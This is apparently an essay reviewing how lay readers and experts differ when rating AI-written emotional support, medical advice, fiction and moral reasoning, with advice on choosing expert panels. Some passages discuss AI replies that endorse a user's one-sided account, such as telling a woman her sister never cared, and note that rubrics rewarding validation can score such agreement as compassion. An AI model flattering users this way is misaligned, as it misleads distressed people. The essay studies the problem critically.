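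In the first of those two, with 247 participants, the AI's replies averaged 4.08 and the crisis responders' averaged 3.47. The AI's lead was 0.83 points when the replies weren't labeled by author and 0.38 when they were, and it was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. Participants chose the AI's reply as better 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them.

The crisis responders train for telephone calls, so short written replies may understate their skill. In a side comparison, their replies scored no higher for compassion than those of lay people the researchers had picked for writing compassionately. The crisis responders wrote replies but did not rate any, so the result does not show how they would have rated the AI's replies.

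These researchers' measure of good support also overlaps with endorsement. In their last experiment, 58 participants rated how responsive each reply was, and one part of that measure, validation, gave credit for agreeing with the person. The AI scored higher than the crisis responders on validation (3.54 against 3.24), and its greater responsiveness explained part of its lead on compassion. A reply telling the woman that her sister never cared might therefore be rated more compassionate because it agrees with her, even though that agreement would worry a counsellor.

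Clinicians and lay people have judged some of the same texts on medical questions in separate studies. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues had clinicians compare ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions from a Reddit forum with answers that physicians had posted there. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6% of evaluations. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that they rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

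Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, repeated the comparison with 65 of those questions and 1,454 lay participants. Each participant imagined being the patient and rated one answer. ChatGPT again scored higher on empathy, 3.25 to 2.60 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations.

Both groups preferred ChatGPT's answers to the physicians', but the physicians' answers were easy to beat. The physicians were answering strangers on a public forum, in their own time, and trained coders rated their answers as far more hurried than ChatGPT's (2.42 against 1.11 on a three-point scale). The coders also found more validation, reassurance and collaborative language in ChatGPT's answers. Physicians might do better when writing to patients they know.

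*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test by comparing GPT-4's advice with replies that mental health professionals had written for a Swedish newspaper's advice column. In the study, 43 licensed clinicians, nearly all psychologists, rated both without being told who had written which. They rated the AI's advice higher for emotional empathy, or sharing the reader's feelings (3.45 against 3.05), and for motivational empathy, the drive to respond helpfully (3.66 against 3.27). The AI also scored slightly higher on understanding the reader's perspective and on scientific quality, but these differences could easily have been chance. The test used only six columns, and one author had written most of the expert replies.

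These clinicians could not tell which advice came from AI, identifying the source correctly 45% of the time. For emotional empathy, they gave advice an average rating of 4.12 when they attributed it to an expert and 2.42 when they attributed it to AI. Franke Föyen and colleagues see this as a bias towards experts, but the clinicians could also have attributed advice to AI because they disliked it.

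Ruben and colleagues can separate the two explanations because they randomly told participants that either a physician or a chatbot had written the answer. ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 for empathy under a physician's name and 3.30 under its own. So labels change ratings, but by much less than the clinicians' guesses would suggest. Researchers who show labels to only one group could easily mistake the effect of the labels for a difference between lay people and experts.

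*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* pooled 13 studies from 2023 and 2024 and also found that AI was rated higher on empathy, by 0.87 standard deviations. The studies covered only written text and used raters who stood in for patients. Patients can be more critical when the answer has consequences. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel rated replies to messages from people with cancer. On medical decisions, 45% of the panel's ratings described the physicians' replies as mostly or fully complete, compared with 15% for the chatbot's. On general patient education, the panel saw no clear difference in completeness or trustworthiness.

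### When both groups rate the same replies

The clearest comparisons come from studies that give both groups the same texts and questions. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) recruited 150 members of the public, about 70% of whom had some experience of therapy, and 23 licensed therapists. Each person judged answers to three questions from an online mental health forum. For every question, they saw one answer by a therapist and one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama.

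Both groups rated the AI's answers higher for clarity, support and respect. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable, although with only 23 therapists, many of the differences would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The AI's answers were much longer, which may have helped. Despite the higher ratings, about three quarters of the public said they would rather take such questions to a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a language model for the kind of advice given in therapy.

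Agreement was just as close in a study of intensive care. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, wrote scenarios about patients near the end of life, with questions from patients or their families. Physicians wrote one set of answers, ChatGPT wrote another, and for a third set physicians revised ChatGPT's drafts. Fifteen doctors, 15 nurses and 15 lay people rated all 45 answers. These are the median scores for empathy, from 1 to 5:

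| Raters | Physician alone | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT's draft, revised by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and nurses | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Lay people | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The groups were also equally consistent about empathy, with a single-rater ICC of 0.28 in each, so professional training didn't help people agree. Only the doctors and nurses rated whether the answers were medically sound, and their ICC for those ratings was lower, at 0.12. None of them was a certified intensive-care specialist, so specialists might have agreed more.

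The groups can rank replies similarly and still score them very differently. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, asked eight chatbots 48 mental health questions. Two psychiatrists and two volunteers without medical training rated every answer for empathy. The table shows how many of each chatbot's 48 answers scored at least 4 out of 5.

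| Chatbot | Psychiatrists | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 26 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 14 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 Think | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Think | 4 | 4 |
| All 384 answers | 109 | 46 |

The same three chatbots rank highest in both columns, but the psychiatrists rated 28% of all the answers highly empathetic and the volunteers 12%. The researchers suggest that psychiatrists may give more weight to clinically appropriate reassurance, and the public to warmth and validation. With two raters in each group, it is just as possible that these volunteers were strict raters. The volunteers were also rating on behalf of an imagined user.

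Lay raters were also stricter than experts in the study of counselling reflections by Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, where they objected to parroting. They were more generous than experts towards ChatGPT's veterinary advice. *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners' medical questions* (Griot and Ward, 2026) compared how 58 members of the public and 103 veterinarians and veterinary students rated answers by ChatGPT and one veterinarian to two questions from pet owners. The public gave ChatGPT significantly higher scores for quality and structure than the veterinary group did, but the groups scored the veterinarian's answers about the same. Their empathy ratings did not differ significantly.

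Griot and Ward think trained readers noticed ChatGPT's less precise terminology. That is plausible, but nobody checked whether the answers were accurate, so the veterinary group may have been right or merely stricter with an unfamiliar style. Ruben and colleagues describe a small rheumatology study with a similar result. Its 17 patients rated a chatbot's answers and physicians' answers about equally, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's lower on comprehensiveness, readability and overall preference. Neither study is specifically about emotional support, though many distressed people ask practical questions too.

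### Which questions divide the groups

Lay people and clinicians will probably agree on which of two chatbots is warmer and comforts people more convincingly, and lay people are easier to recruit. This agreement applies to ratings averaged over many replies and raters.

The groups are much less interchangeable when a study reports a level, such as the percentage of replies that are empathetic. In the study of eight chatbots, replacing psychiatrists with volunteers cut that percentage by more than half. Researchers cannot apply a standard adjustment because lay raters were stricter than experts in some studies and more generous in others. They therefore need to state which group judged the replies when they report such a percentage.

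The groups also tend to differ on whether the content is sound, although the direct evidence comes from two small studies outside mental health. Lay panels report fewer cases of a reply endorsing the user's account than experts do, even when the rubric covers endorsement. Two counsellors would probably catch more cases than a lay panel, but the pair in *What Users Cannot See* disagreed too often for their judgments to be conclusive. A researcher who needs to measure endorsement should first write a definition that experts can apply consistently, then test whether lay raters can learn it.

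## How the groups differ on stories and moral reasoning

Counsellors can judge a supportive reply against accepted practice, but fiction and moral choices have no agreed right answers, and specialists in both fields disagree among themselves. Trained and general readers can reach opposite judgments of AI-written fiction, although training a model on an author's books has led them to agree. Laypeople have done most of the judging of moral reasoning, so there is much less evidence of how far experts would agree with them.

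### Two kinds of reader, the same excerpts

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes compete with language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami. Both worked from the same brief, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the new excerpt should cover. Each excerpt was at most 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini first wrote from this brief alone. The researchers then *fine-tuned* 30 versions of ChatGPT, training each one further on the complete works of one living author.

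The 28 writers also served as the trained readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific. Both groups compared pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. In half the comparisons they chose the better-written excerpt, and in the other half they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. They made 10,920 comparisons in all.

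| Comparison | Trained readers: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | General readers: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompting alone | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Style, prompting alone | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Quality, after fine-tuning | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, after fine-tuning | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The *odds* of choosing the AI's excerpt are the share of choices that went to it divided by the share that went to the human excerpt. The *odds ratio* in this study is those odds divided by the odds of choosing the human excerpt. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means the human excerpt was chosen more often. If 70% of choices go to the AI, its odds are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, the human excerpt's odds are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43, and the ratio is about 5.4.

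Odds ratios can make a preference look larger than it is. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 as six- to eightfold preferences for human writing, but converting them back to choice frequencies shows that trained readers chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI excerpt.

With prompting alone, general readers thought the AI wrote better, and trained readers disagreed. After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI, general readers by a wider margin. A researcher who had recruited only general readers would have reported that the AI wrote better in both conditions and missed the change in trained readers' preference.

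### A clear preference with little agreement

General readers barely agreed with one another. Their kappa for quality was 0.08 with prompting alone and 0.12 after fine-tuning, while their kappa for style rose from 0.10 to 0.26. Trained readers agreed more, with kappas from 0.41 to 0.67.

Low agreement can coexist with a real preference, as it did among the raters who split 65 to 35 over two chatbot replies. General readers leaned towards the AI's writing overall but disagreed about which particular excerpts were better. They chose the fine-tuned model's excerpts 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. Random clicking can't explain this, because it would have pulled both figures towards 50%. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the reasons for their choices.

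Trained readers agreed with each other more, but this doesn't prove that they had better taste. They came from similar programmes and may have learned to admire the same things. They were also judging their peers' writing, which could have biased them towards the human excerpts. Loyalty can't have been decisive, since they preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to their peers'. Shared taste could still explain both results, because the fine-tuned model had learned from the sort of author that writing programmes hold up as an example.

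Trained readers disliked clichés, among other things. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt the higher its Pangram score, while general readers showed no such aversion. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and trained readers' choices. After fine-tuning, that figure fell to 1.3%, which could be chance. Clichés and two other features of style together explained only about a quarter of the link in the prompted excerpts, so most of what put trained readers off remains unidentified.

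### How far fine-tuning closed the gap

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, the 2026 study with 131 lay readers, reports a smaller difference between the groups after fine-tuning. It appears to use the same 28 writers, excerpts and expert judgements, so it is best read as a second analysis with different lay readers. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and each group's result was its majority choice. With prompting alone, experts preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7% of pairs and lay readers in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the gap was 6.7 points and no longer statistically significant.

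The groups may still have disagreed after fine-tuning, because the analysis had only 90 pairs, which gives a gap of this size a margin of error of roughly 14 points. With 516 general readers, Chakrabarty and colleagues still found a significant difference, 58% against 70%. Majority votes can also exaggerate a preference. With prompting alone, individual trained readers chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time, but the majority chose it in 82.7% of pairs.

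Readers in the 2026 study also explained their choices. Lay readers praised writing that flowed well, was better organised or easier to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and said more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and the effect of particular images. One lay reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" Wallace was famous for very long sentences, so this complaint, though a fair report of the reader's experience, is a poor test of whether the excerpt resembles his writing.

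The experts' standards were less settled than their explanations suggest. In later interviews, 21 of them discussed choices in which they or their colleagues had preferred the AI's writing. One admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more original one. Several said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

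Which group researchers should rely on depends on the claim they want to make. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether AI text could compete with authors' books in the market, a question that matters in copyright law. General readers are closer to the book-buying public, so their liking for prompted AI text is evidence on that point even if writing teachers disagree with them. A blind quiz in *The New York Times*, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, had a similar result, with 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferring the AI's passages. But choosing between two free excerpts is different from buying a novel, and readers might choose differently if they knew which one a machine had written. Researchers who want to claim that AI can match the craft of trained writers need judges with expertise in writing.

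### Two profiles of reader

Earlier studies of AI fiction had contradicted each other. Lay readers often favoured the AI, while critics usually favoured human authors. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain this by working out what each reader valued. They combined five existing collections, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and proceeded in four steps:

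1. They measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, variety of topics and changes in emotional tone.
2. For each reader, they took pairs of stories that the reader had scored differently and subtracted one story's features from the other's.
3. They trained a separate model to predict from those differences which story the reader had preferred. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.
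4. They recorded how much each feature had helped the predictions, giving every reader a list of weights, and had a clustering program sort the lists into two groups.

The analysis treats a reader's liking for a story as a weighted sum of 17 features, U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇, where each x is a feature and each w is how much the reader cares about it. The random forests also let features interact, which improved the predictions.

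The program had no information about readers' expertise, but the two groups it formed largely matched their levels of expertise. Marco and colleagues call the first group surface-focused. Its members, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. Members of the second group, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to variety of themes, rhythm, rhetorical devices and shifts in feeling. Literature students fell into both groups.

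However, no collection had both lay readers and experts. Each one paired a single kind of reader with its own stories, and the competition differed too:

| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | Choices favouring AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | One small model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 models | 23.0% |
| 6 critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
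| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The fifth collection used 10 crowdworkers. Experts may have rejected AI stories because of their expertise, or because those stories were compared with *New Yorker* fiction. The weights also depend on which stories were compared, since a model can learn that a reader cares about a feature only if the stories differ in it. Pron's synopses varied more in emotional tone than GPT-4's, so a critic who preferred Pron for his plots could still appear to care about emotional variation.

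Marco and colleagues take the pattern's consistency across five collections as a sign that it is robust, but acknowledge that their division into experts and non-experts depends on the collection. Because expertise and story collection always change together, consistency can't show which of them explains the pattern. The creative-writing studies provide better support because both groups read the same pairs and still differed. The lay readers' comments about flow and clarity also fit the surface-focused profile fairly well. The profiles are therefore a plausible description of what the groups tend to value, but they are too uncertain to predict how a new panel will vote.

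### Moral reasoning judged by the public

An AI may do some parts of a moral judgement better than others. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested five parts: picking out the morally relevant facts, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion and noticing what information is missing. Both of its experiments used the same six language models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

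The first used 12 vignettes from published research. Such vignettes tend to make the tasks easier, because they leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "lie" that point to the moral issue. The human answers came from 22 members of the public, and the researchers kept the best one for each vignette. Then 590 lay assessors compared pairs of answers and judged which was better on each of the five tasks. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and every model did better on at least one.

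For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. Suppose the woman's message about the memorial also described the flowers, the parking and the caterer, and mentioned in passing that her sister had just left hospital. An adviser would first have to notice that the sister's hospital stay matters. A separate group of 586 lay assessors judged the answers to these cases.

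The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which turns many pairwise choices into a strength score for each competitor. For picking out relevant facts, the scores imply the following win rates against the lay answers.

| Model | Published vignettes | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
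| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, which is true for DeepSeek and Claude. But both the original advantage and the later deficit were modest, and half of the models were not clearly worse than the lay answers on the new cases. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the facts. No model differed clearly from the lay answers in explaining why facts mattered or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini did better at noticing missing information.

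Burying the facts may have caused the drop, as the researchers believe, but other things changed between the experiments. The published vignettes may have been in the models' training data. New people wrote the human answers, which may have been better the second time. Most assessors in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada, while most in the second lived in Britain. GPT-4o, which held up well, had helped to rewrite the cases. A cleaner test would give the same assessors two versions of each case, one with the facts easy to find and one with them buried.

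Assessors also agreed with each other less strongly than the raw percentages suggest. On average, 72% of assessors in the first experiment and 73% in the second sided with the majority on a given comparison. If eight to twelve assessors chose between two answers at random, the majority would average a little over 60%. Many of the individual verdicts must have been close.

### Philosophers' answers, and who judged them

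Twelve professional moral philosophers wrote answers for the second experiment, and the researchers chose the best of three for each case. On all five tasks, lay assessors rated the philosophers' answers about the same as those from members of the public. Kilov and colleagues had expected the philosophers to do better, and took the result to suggest that ordinary people could reason about these cases at a comparable level.

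The philosophers wrote answers but didn't judge any. Their reasoning didn't impress lay assessors more than the public's did, but this could be because the assessors failed to appreciate things the philosophers noticed. The selection also favored the public, since each of its chosen answers had beaten more rivals, usually four or five. The study is good evidence of what lay people find persuasive in moral reasoning, but it can't show whether philosophers would have chosen the same answers or seen the same reversal.

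### An AI against a newspaper ethicist

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source. They rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by university undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributed the result to writing style.

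Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, chose a stronger opponent and reduced the difference in style. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them after seeing one example of Appiah's writing. In a pilot study in 2023, they asked three groups which advice was more useful without revealing who had written it:

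| Readers | Share of choices favouring GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Members of the public, from Prolific | 59.6% |
| Academics and clergy with expertise in ethics | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |

Only the public's preference was statistically significant. The data don't show whether the experts agreed with the public or were more sceptical, because only 11 experts made these choices and the 95% confidence interval for their preference runs from about 34% to 75%. That range is consistent with a strong preference for either Appiah or GPT-4. The business students' figure is better established, and it gives no sign that they preferred the AI.

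A reader might also want more from moral advice than usefulness. Advice can be useful because it is clear and practical, even if it overlooks someone's rights. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the substance of the advice from how well GPT-4 expressed it.

In the main experiment, with 642 lay participants, knowing who had written the advice reduced GPT-4's share of choices from 53.7% to 46.8%. When participants had to choose an adviser before seeing any advice, the AI's share was 27.4%. On four dilemmas, however, participants who had read the advice were less likely to choose the AI than those who hadn't. These dilemmas were less emotional, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, and Appiah had said plainly what to do while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

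### When philosophers write the criteria

Experts can also judge indirectly, by writing the criteria used to grade answers. For MoReBench, a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, philosophers wrote criteria for each case, and a language model checks whether an AI's answer meets them. Leading models score only about 60 to 75%, which looks like evidence that they reason poorly.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) dispute that conclusion with a new analysis of MoReBench. They point out that the philosophers had listed everything a good analysis might consider, while the models had written ordinary answers. When three leading models wrote lists of criteria instead, they covered 84 to 89% of what the philosophers had included. Lazar had also worked on *Discerning What Matters*, which the new paper lists among the sceptical studies.

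They also found fault with the philosophers' lists of criteria. Under the benchmark's rules, each criterion should describe something that most good answers would include, but a language model judged 44% of the criteria too specific, for instance because they combined two demands or tied the answer to one line of argument. After language models rewrote those criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

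This is a useful warning about expert rubrics, since a philosopher's criterion may reflect a personal approach to a case more than a shared standard. It is weaker evidence that the models reason well, because Zhu and Lazar relied on language models to find the faults, rewrite the criteria and score the answers. The new criteria were also easy to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on them, and the far more capable GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. With scores this close, the rewriting may have removed some of the demands that made the test useful.

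No one had philosophers write ordinary answers to these dilemmas, so, as Zhu and Lazar concede, a score of 60% could be above or below human level. They also limit their claim to structured dilemmas and accept that a model might fail in messier situations where it has to discern what matters. Their results are therefore compatible with the reversal Kilov and colleagues found.

### Are philosophers better judges?

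The case for using philosophers starts from an analogy with physicists, who don't poll the public about physics. Philosophers have spent years learning to draw distinctions and to see the point of a hypothetical case. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, reviews this "expertise defence", which holds that the mistakes of untrained people cast no doubt on the judgements of philosophers. He considers a strong version, in which philosophers are far better than laypeople at judging cases in their field, and a weaker one, in which they are only less easily swayed by irrelevant factors.

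Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested the second version on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one task, participants read that a disease would kill 800 people and were offered two programmes. The first would certainly save 200. The second had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Some participants instead read how many people would die under each programme. In what is called a *framing effect*, people tend to take the safe option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, although the outcomes are identical.

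Another task tested for an *order effect*, in which the verdict on a case depends on what people read before it. Participants considered switching a runaway boxcar onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. They also considered pushing or dropping someone into its path to save the five. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people were more likely to judge switching and pushing alike if they had read about pushing first.

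Philosophers showed substantial effects of both kinds, no smaller than those of the other academics. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they were experts on these problems or already had stable opinions about them. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case, but this made no difference. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed the order effects among moral philosophers.

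The comparison group consisted of highly educated academics, so the study doesn't compare philosophers with the general public, but it counts heavily against the idea that philosophical training protects people from these effects. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich argue that the expertise defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better. In their research, philosophers judged an action differently depending on whether they imagined doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Non-philosophers shifted by about the same amount in the opposite direction, so the philosophers' judgments were different but no more consistent.

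Philosophers also disagree with each other. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned how to advise doctors from a single medical ethicist's judgements. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and ethical frameworks. A study that uses one philosopher's verdicts as its answer key has the same limitation, because a second philosopher might have given different verdicts.

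Horvath concludes that philosophers' special talent for intuitive verdicts is "largely a myth". He doesn't deny that they have other expertise, and he defends the view that good philosophical work on cases depends more on argument than on intuition. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. Checking an AI's moral reasoning for gaps takes a similar skill.

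A philosopher may be more likely than a lay reader to notice that the reply about the memorial treats the sister's absence as proof of indifference, and to explain why that doesn't follow, though the philosopher may have no special authority on whether she behaved badly. Researchers could test this by asking philosophers and lay assessors to look for specific flaws in the same answers, including some that the researchers had planted. The planted flaws would give the study a partial answer key without anyone having to settle which moral verdict is right.

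## Choosing experts and testing whether they share a standard

"Mental health professional" covers people with very different training, and someone who knows a lot about suicide risk may know little about how sisters fall out. Researchers therefore need to match the profession to the claim being judged. Four kinds of judge could help assess the reply to the woman whose sister missed their mother's memorial.

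| Judge | Best placed to assess | Less help with |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Whether her message shows signs of depression or suicide risk, and whether the reply handles them safely | Whether the reply is fair to her sister |
| Family therapist | Whether the reply takes sides on one person's account, and whether that is sound practice | Whether she needs medical treatment |
| Communication scholar | Which of her claims the wording accepts, softens or leaves open | Whether the reply is clinically sound |
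| People who have lived through such a rift | How such a reply might come across, and what professionals overlook | What this particular woman feels |

A study of whether chatbots endorse one-sided accounts needs family therapists or communication scholars. Psychiatrists matter more if some of the messages hint at suicide. If the study recruits only one person from each profession and the family therapist disagrees with everyone else, nobody can tell whether the reason is the profession or the person.

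### People who have lived through it

In *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025) argue that first-hand experience is a form of expertise that developers should use when designing and evaluating AI. They argue it can reveal harms and blind spots that don't show up in other data. They offer a framework but do not test whether people with relevant experience judge AI outputs better than others do. They also apply the term "lived experience" to health practitioners' experience of their work, so researchers who report using a "lived-experience panel" should say which experience they recruited for.

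In studies by Israelashvili and colleagues, people who had been through an experience similar to the speaker's were worse at reading the speaker's emotions. That is a reason not to let a panel of such people decide what the woman feels, but they could still help write the criteria. The developers of VERA-MH, a safety test for chatbots, asked people with lived experience of mental health problems or suicidal thoughts to comment on a draft rubric.

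Researchers should also recruit people from both sides of family rifts. A panel made up only of people whose relatives let them down may find the chatbot's agreement natural, while someone who once stayed away from a funeral may immediately notice what the reply assumes about the sister.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

A licence shows that someone completed their training. It doesn't show that they are good at rating chatbot replies, just as a philosophy degree didn't protect moral philosophers from framing effects. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out when professional intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose snap decisions were often excellent. They expected to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed on two conditions:

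- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what is going on.
- The person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, and they learned from the later tests whether they had been right. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition because large-scale events are too complex to predict. Experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

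A therapist predicting whether the memorial reply will help the woman has few cues, because her one message contains little about her and almost nothing about her sister. In their own practice, therapists may get feedback when they see a client again the following week and learn how a remark affected them, but a rater never learns what happened to a stranger who wrote to a chatbot. A therapist could therefore rate thousands of replies without getting any better at this prediction.

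It is easier to judge whether the reply states the woman's guess about her sister as fact, because the cues are in the text and a trainer can give feedback on practice examples. So the same therapist can judge one question on a form well and another poorly. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed psychiatrists, clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and court judges among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly. Nurses and physicians did well at some tasks and badly at others. None of those tasks involved rating a chatbot's reply, so the list is a reason to test candidates rather than to exclude psychiatrists.

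People can feel certain of their judgements without having any skill, so candidates need to be tested. Researchers who study experts at work often ask practitioners which colleagues they would turn to. This can separate excellent practitioners from others with the same years of experience. Researchers can also check candidates' consistency by showing them a few replies twice, some days apart. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's own judgements, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, probably because they applied the clinicians' rules more consistently.

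### The clinician's illusion

Professionals learn from the cases that reach them, and those cases are not typical. Suppose that 100 people in a town fall out with a sibling each year. Ninety make up after a month, and ten stay estranged for five years. On any given day, about 50 long rifts are under way (10 a year × 5 years) and only seven or eight short ones (90 a year × 1/12 of a year). A therapist who saw a cross-section of current rifts would find that nearly nine in ten were long, even though only a tenth of new rifts become long.

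The *clinician's illusion* is the mistake of treating such a caseload as typical of all cases. In practice the caseload is probably even more skewed, because people whose rifts heal quickly seldom see a therapist about them. A family therapist might therefore read the memorial message as the start of a long estrangement and mark the reply down heavily for encouraging it, even though most people who write such a message will be speaking to their sister again by the next month.

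The evidence that this distorts ratings of AI is indirect and mixed. In *Psychiatric Disorder in General Populations*, a study of a New York neighbourhood, psychiatrists who interviewed members of the public in person were less likely to class them as psychiatric cases than judges who read written interview records. People who rate chatbots also work from written records, so they too may see more illness than is there. But that result concerns the interview format and may have nothing to do with the patients the judges usually see.

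*A comparison of self report and clinical diagnostic interviews* reports that psychiatrists examined 349 Baltimore residents and diagnosed many cases of major depression that a structured interview had missed. The low agreement between the two methods (kappa = 0.20) can't show whether the psychiatrists overdiagnosed depression or the structured interview missed real cases.

Clinicians did not tend to over-read risk in the study closest to AI evaluation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians judged the suicide risk of simulated users, each designed to represent a particular risk level. They matched the intended level in 72% of their ratings and chose a lower one in 53 of the 59 mismatches, though the simulated users may have failed to express the intended risk.

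None of this work compared raters with different caseloads. To test for the illusion, researchers could ask therapists who mostly treat long estrangements and bereavement volunteers who meet a wider range of families to rate the same replies. Meanwhile, they can at least tell raters who the users are, so that raters don't have to assume the users resemble their own patients.

### Finding candidates and reporting who refused

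A list that defines the profession, such as a licensing register, is a better starting point for choosing experts than the people researchers already know or employ, who make up most expert panels. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed AI researchers this way. The team collected the email addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022 and wrote to a random selection of 10,550. Of the 9,407 who received the email, 582 (6.2%) took part and 502 finished. The invitation mentioned AI but not the specific topic, to avoid over-recruiting people with strong views on it. Each participant received the equivalent of $50.

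With a response rate of 6.2%, a sample could be heavily biased, but reporting the figure lets readers judge that risk. Counsellors who agree to rate chatbots may be unusually keen on them or unusually worried about them. A study should report how many people it invited, how many received the invitation, how many declined and why, how many failed any screening test, and how many finished.

Before accepting a candidate, researchers should:

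- check the person's licence against the public register
- ask how recently they have worked with the kind of situation in the study
- ask what they think of people using AI for emotional support
- ask about any connection with the system or the test materials
- give them a short practice batch that includes some deliberate faults.

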